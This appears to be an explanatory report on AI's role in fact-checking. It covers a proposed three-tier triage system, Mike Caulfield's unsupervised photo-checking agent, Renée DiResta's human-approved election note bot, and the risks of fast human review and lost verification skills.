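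Staff cuts give an organisation more reason to hand work to AI, but leave fewer people to review what the AI produces. Nearly half of the organisations (48.9%) named the high cost of AI as an obstacle.

### A proposal for dividing the work

Most of the fact-checkers in the Bozkurt study wanted volunteers and AI to share the work with professionals, not replace them. Some already use Community Notes to find leads. One called the system "a good idea that has been badly implemented", and others complained that notes appear too slowly, especially on divisive subjects.

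Bozkurt and colleagues turned these views into a proposed system with three tiers:

- Users flag posts, and AI classifies them and decides who should handle each one.
- Volunteers, with AI helping to draft and edit, add quick context to low-stakes claims that are easy to verify or that someone has already checked.
- Professionals, also with AI tools, investigate claims that are complex, highly contested or potentially harmful. Volunteers can pass claims up to them.

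The flood photograph would probably go to the volunteers, since outdated images are one of the paper's examples of an easy claim. A post saying the flood had poisoned the city's drinking water would go to the professionals.

Nobody has tested this system as a whole, and the first tier could be its weak point because the AI has to assess the stakes before anyone has investigated. Suppose users flag 1,000 posts, of which 50 are high-stakes. If the AI correctly identifies 80% of these and wrongly sends 10% of the others to professionals, the professionals receive 135 posts but only 40 need their attention, so the base-rate effect again wastes scarce professional time. The other ten high-stakes posts go to volunteers, who would have to notice the mistake.

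A platform would also have to decide whether volunteer raters must approve a professional's verdict. Requiring their approval could still leave the most divisive claims uncorrected, but without it, critics may repeat Meta's complaint that experts have too much influence.

The interviews show that many fact-checkers would accept such a system, which matters because it could not run without them. But they have a financial interest in the question, since volunteer notes threaten their income. They also commented on AI note writers before seeing much of what the tools could do, as the interviewers asked about a feature that would "soon" arrive and the measured results in the previous section came later.

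### Eighty-two photographs overnight

*Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes handing far more of the process to an AI agent. Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, tuned the agent on a couple of hundred examples and then gave it 82 new photographs from X. It worked through them overnight without supervision and wrote an explanation with links for each.

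One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a report of a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy and found an announcement that the Xbox edition would not reach North American shops until June 2005. The Xbox copies alone would prove only that the date was wrong, but together with the interview and some distorted lettering, they are strong evidence that the scene never happened.

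Another picture showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a 2023 photograph of him on a film set, wearing a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The paper in his hand, a white car and the pattern on a wall were the same in both pictures, so someone had altered the clothes.

Many of the checks relied on older ones, because the photograph was a copy or variation of something that fact-checkers had already debunked. Caulfield considers this normal, since human fact-checkers do it too. The agent could not read SynthID, a watermark that identifies some AI-generated images, so he added that test to a couple of the checks by hand, which took about 30 seconds.

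Caulfield calls the results brilliant, although he says they still need human validation. He predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a "largely batched, AI-driven process". In February 2026, only 5.8% of fact-checking organisations thought AI would take the lead in their work within three years, while 73% expected it to play a supporting role. But AI has improved a great deal since then, and people whose profession is at stake may be slow to predict such a change.

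### An election bot that had to wait

A month earlier, the researcher Renée DiResta had published a more cautious account, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). It describes an AI note writer that looks for requests for notes on posts about US elections. Several models sort the posts, draft corrections and check one another's work. DiResta still approves each note before it goes to the raters, because the bot is at an early stage and doesn't always work smoothly.

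Some election claims, such as what time the polls close, are easy to check, but rumours about something that has just happened are much harder. State and local government websites and social networks often block bots. If an election official explains an incident on Facebook, a person can read it immediately, but a fact-checking bot may have to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the explanation elsewhere.

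Sometimes the evidence needed to check a claim isn't available yet. If a video seems to show a poll worker destroying ballots, someone has to ask the people who were there, and on election day they are busy running the election. The bot can't reject every rumour that resembles an old one, because a few turn out to be true. Other AI tools have got recent events wrong by answering too soon. According to Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, Grok and Google Lens's AI summaries both presented fake images as real pictures of the train attack at Huntingdon that November.

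Even a good correction may never appear. In an example DiResta gives from before she built her bot, an influencer cited changing vote counts on the Associated Press website as evidence of fraud in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The AP, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the allegation, and fact-checkers quickly published articles. People and AI writers proposed notes, but none got enough support from raters. According to The Straits Times, X's owner, Elon Musk, promoted some of the false midterm claims that later went without notes.

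### Why the two cases differ

Much of the difference comes from the material and from what each system had to achieve.

| | Caulfield's agent | DiResta's bot |
|---|---|---|
| Typical item | A photograph | A rumour about a recent local event |
| Useful evidence | Earlier copies, old news reports, details in the picture | Statements from officials and witnesses |
| Main difficulty | Finding the right page | The page may be blocked or may not exist yet |
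| Who has to accept the result | Caulfield | DiResta, then raters who usually disagree |

The flood photograph involves both kinds of problem. An agent like Caulfield's could probably trace the picture. But if the operator's website blocked the agent and no reporter had visited the station, a person would still have to phone to find out whether it flooded this morning.

Both systems also depend on professionals' published work. Caulfield's agent reused old fact-checks, and DiResta's bot waited for new reports. Job losses among journalists and fact-checkers would hurt such systems most on local events that nobody else covers.

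Caulfield's report shows that an agent can produce some impressive checks without supervision, but not how often the agent is wrong, because he gives no count of errors. He also built the agent, judged its work and chose which examples to publish. Even if he had found no errors in the 82 checks, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%, or about three wrong checks a night. To compare the agent with professionals, someone would have to give both the same photographs, including plenty of genuine ones, and have independent judges rate the verdicts without knowing who produced them.

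DiResta's report is good evidence that blocked websites and missing sources can stop a bot, because she saw it happen, but it doesn't show how common these problems are for other bots. Her bot could read posts on X if she paid for access, so a company with more money might avoid some of the delays, but money wouldn't help if nobody had yet found out what happened.

### From investigating to reviewing

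If Caulfield is right, fact-checkers will spend less time looking for evidence and more time judging what an agent has found. Judging could still be a lot of work, since 82 checks at ten minutes each would take one person nearly 14 hours to review. At three minutes each, they would take about four hours, but the reviewer would barely have time to open the links. One of Caulfield's examples, about a back brace that President Kennedy wore, has eight links.

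Reviewing quickly is riskier than it looks. If three of the 82 checks are wrong, the reviewer has to stay alert through 79 correct ones to catch them, and automation bias makes this harder. In *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 election, one journalist compared answers from two AI systems and double-checked facts where the answers differed. This saves time but misses any mistakes the two systems share. Another journalist said she would have preferred to do the work by hand if she had had the time.

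Fact-checkers could also lose the skills they need to review well. Someone who has traced hundreds of photographs knows that a reverse image search can miss a mirrored copy. A newcomer who has only approved finished checks may not notice that the agent never tried flipping the image. In *On Controlled Change* (2025), Dutch journalists worried that AI would erode verification as a practice, and one said, "You cannot let a computer do your thinking". The study relied on interviews and did not measure anyone's skill over time, so it does not show whether skills declined.

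Automating some steps can also give fact-checkers a chance to learn new ones. The Arab organisations that began checking speeches live could do so because software had taken over transcription and monitoring. Monitoring is safer to automate than investigation, because fact-checkers still investigate each claim and so stay in practice. If an agent delivers finished checks, they lose that practice unless their employer sets aside some cases for them to investigate from the beginning.

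The German media representatives in *From Trust to Truth* agreed that fact-checkers must be able to understand and verify an AI's conclusions, so that they can explain how they reached a finding when the public asks. An editor who has spent three minutes on a check can point to its links, but may not know what other explanations the agent considered or why it rejected them. The checks Caulfield published also cite only web pages and images, whereas Full Fact's staff often contact the person who made the claim. That person may have evidence that is not online, or may agree to correct the claim.

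Readers may not know how much of a check came from AI. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 40% of the organisations that answered the question said they tell readers when AI plays a significant part in producing a check, 4.6% said they do not, and 51.5% said the question did not apply to them. Many in this last group presumably use AI for research and don't regard that as significant. That is reasonable when the software only finds a document that a person then reads, but much less reasonable when it has gathered all the evidence and proposed the verdict.
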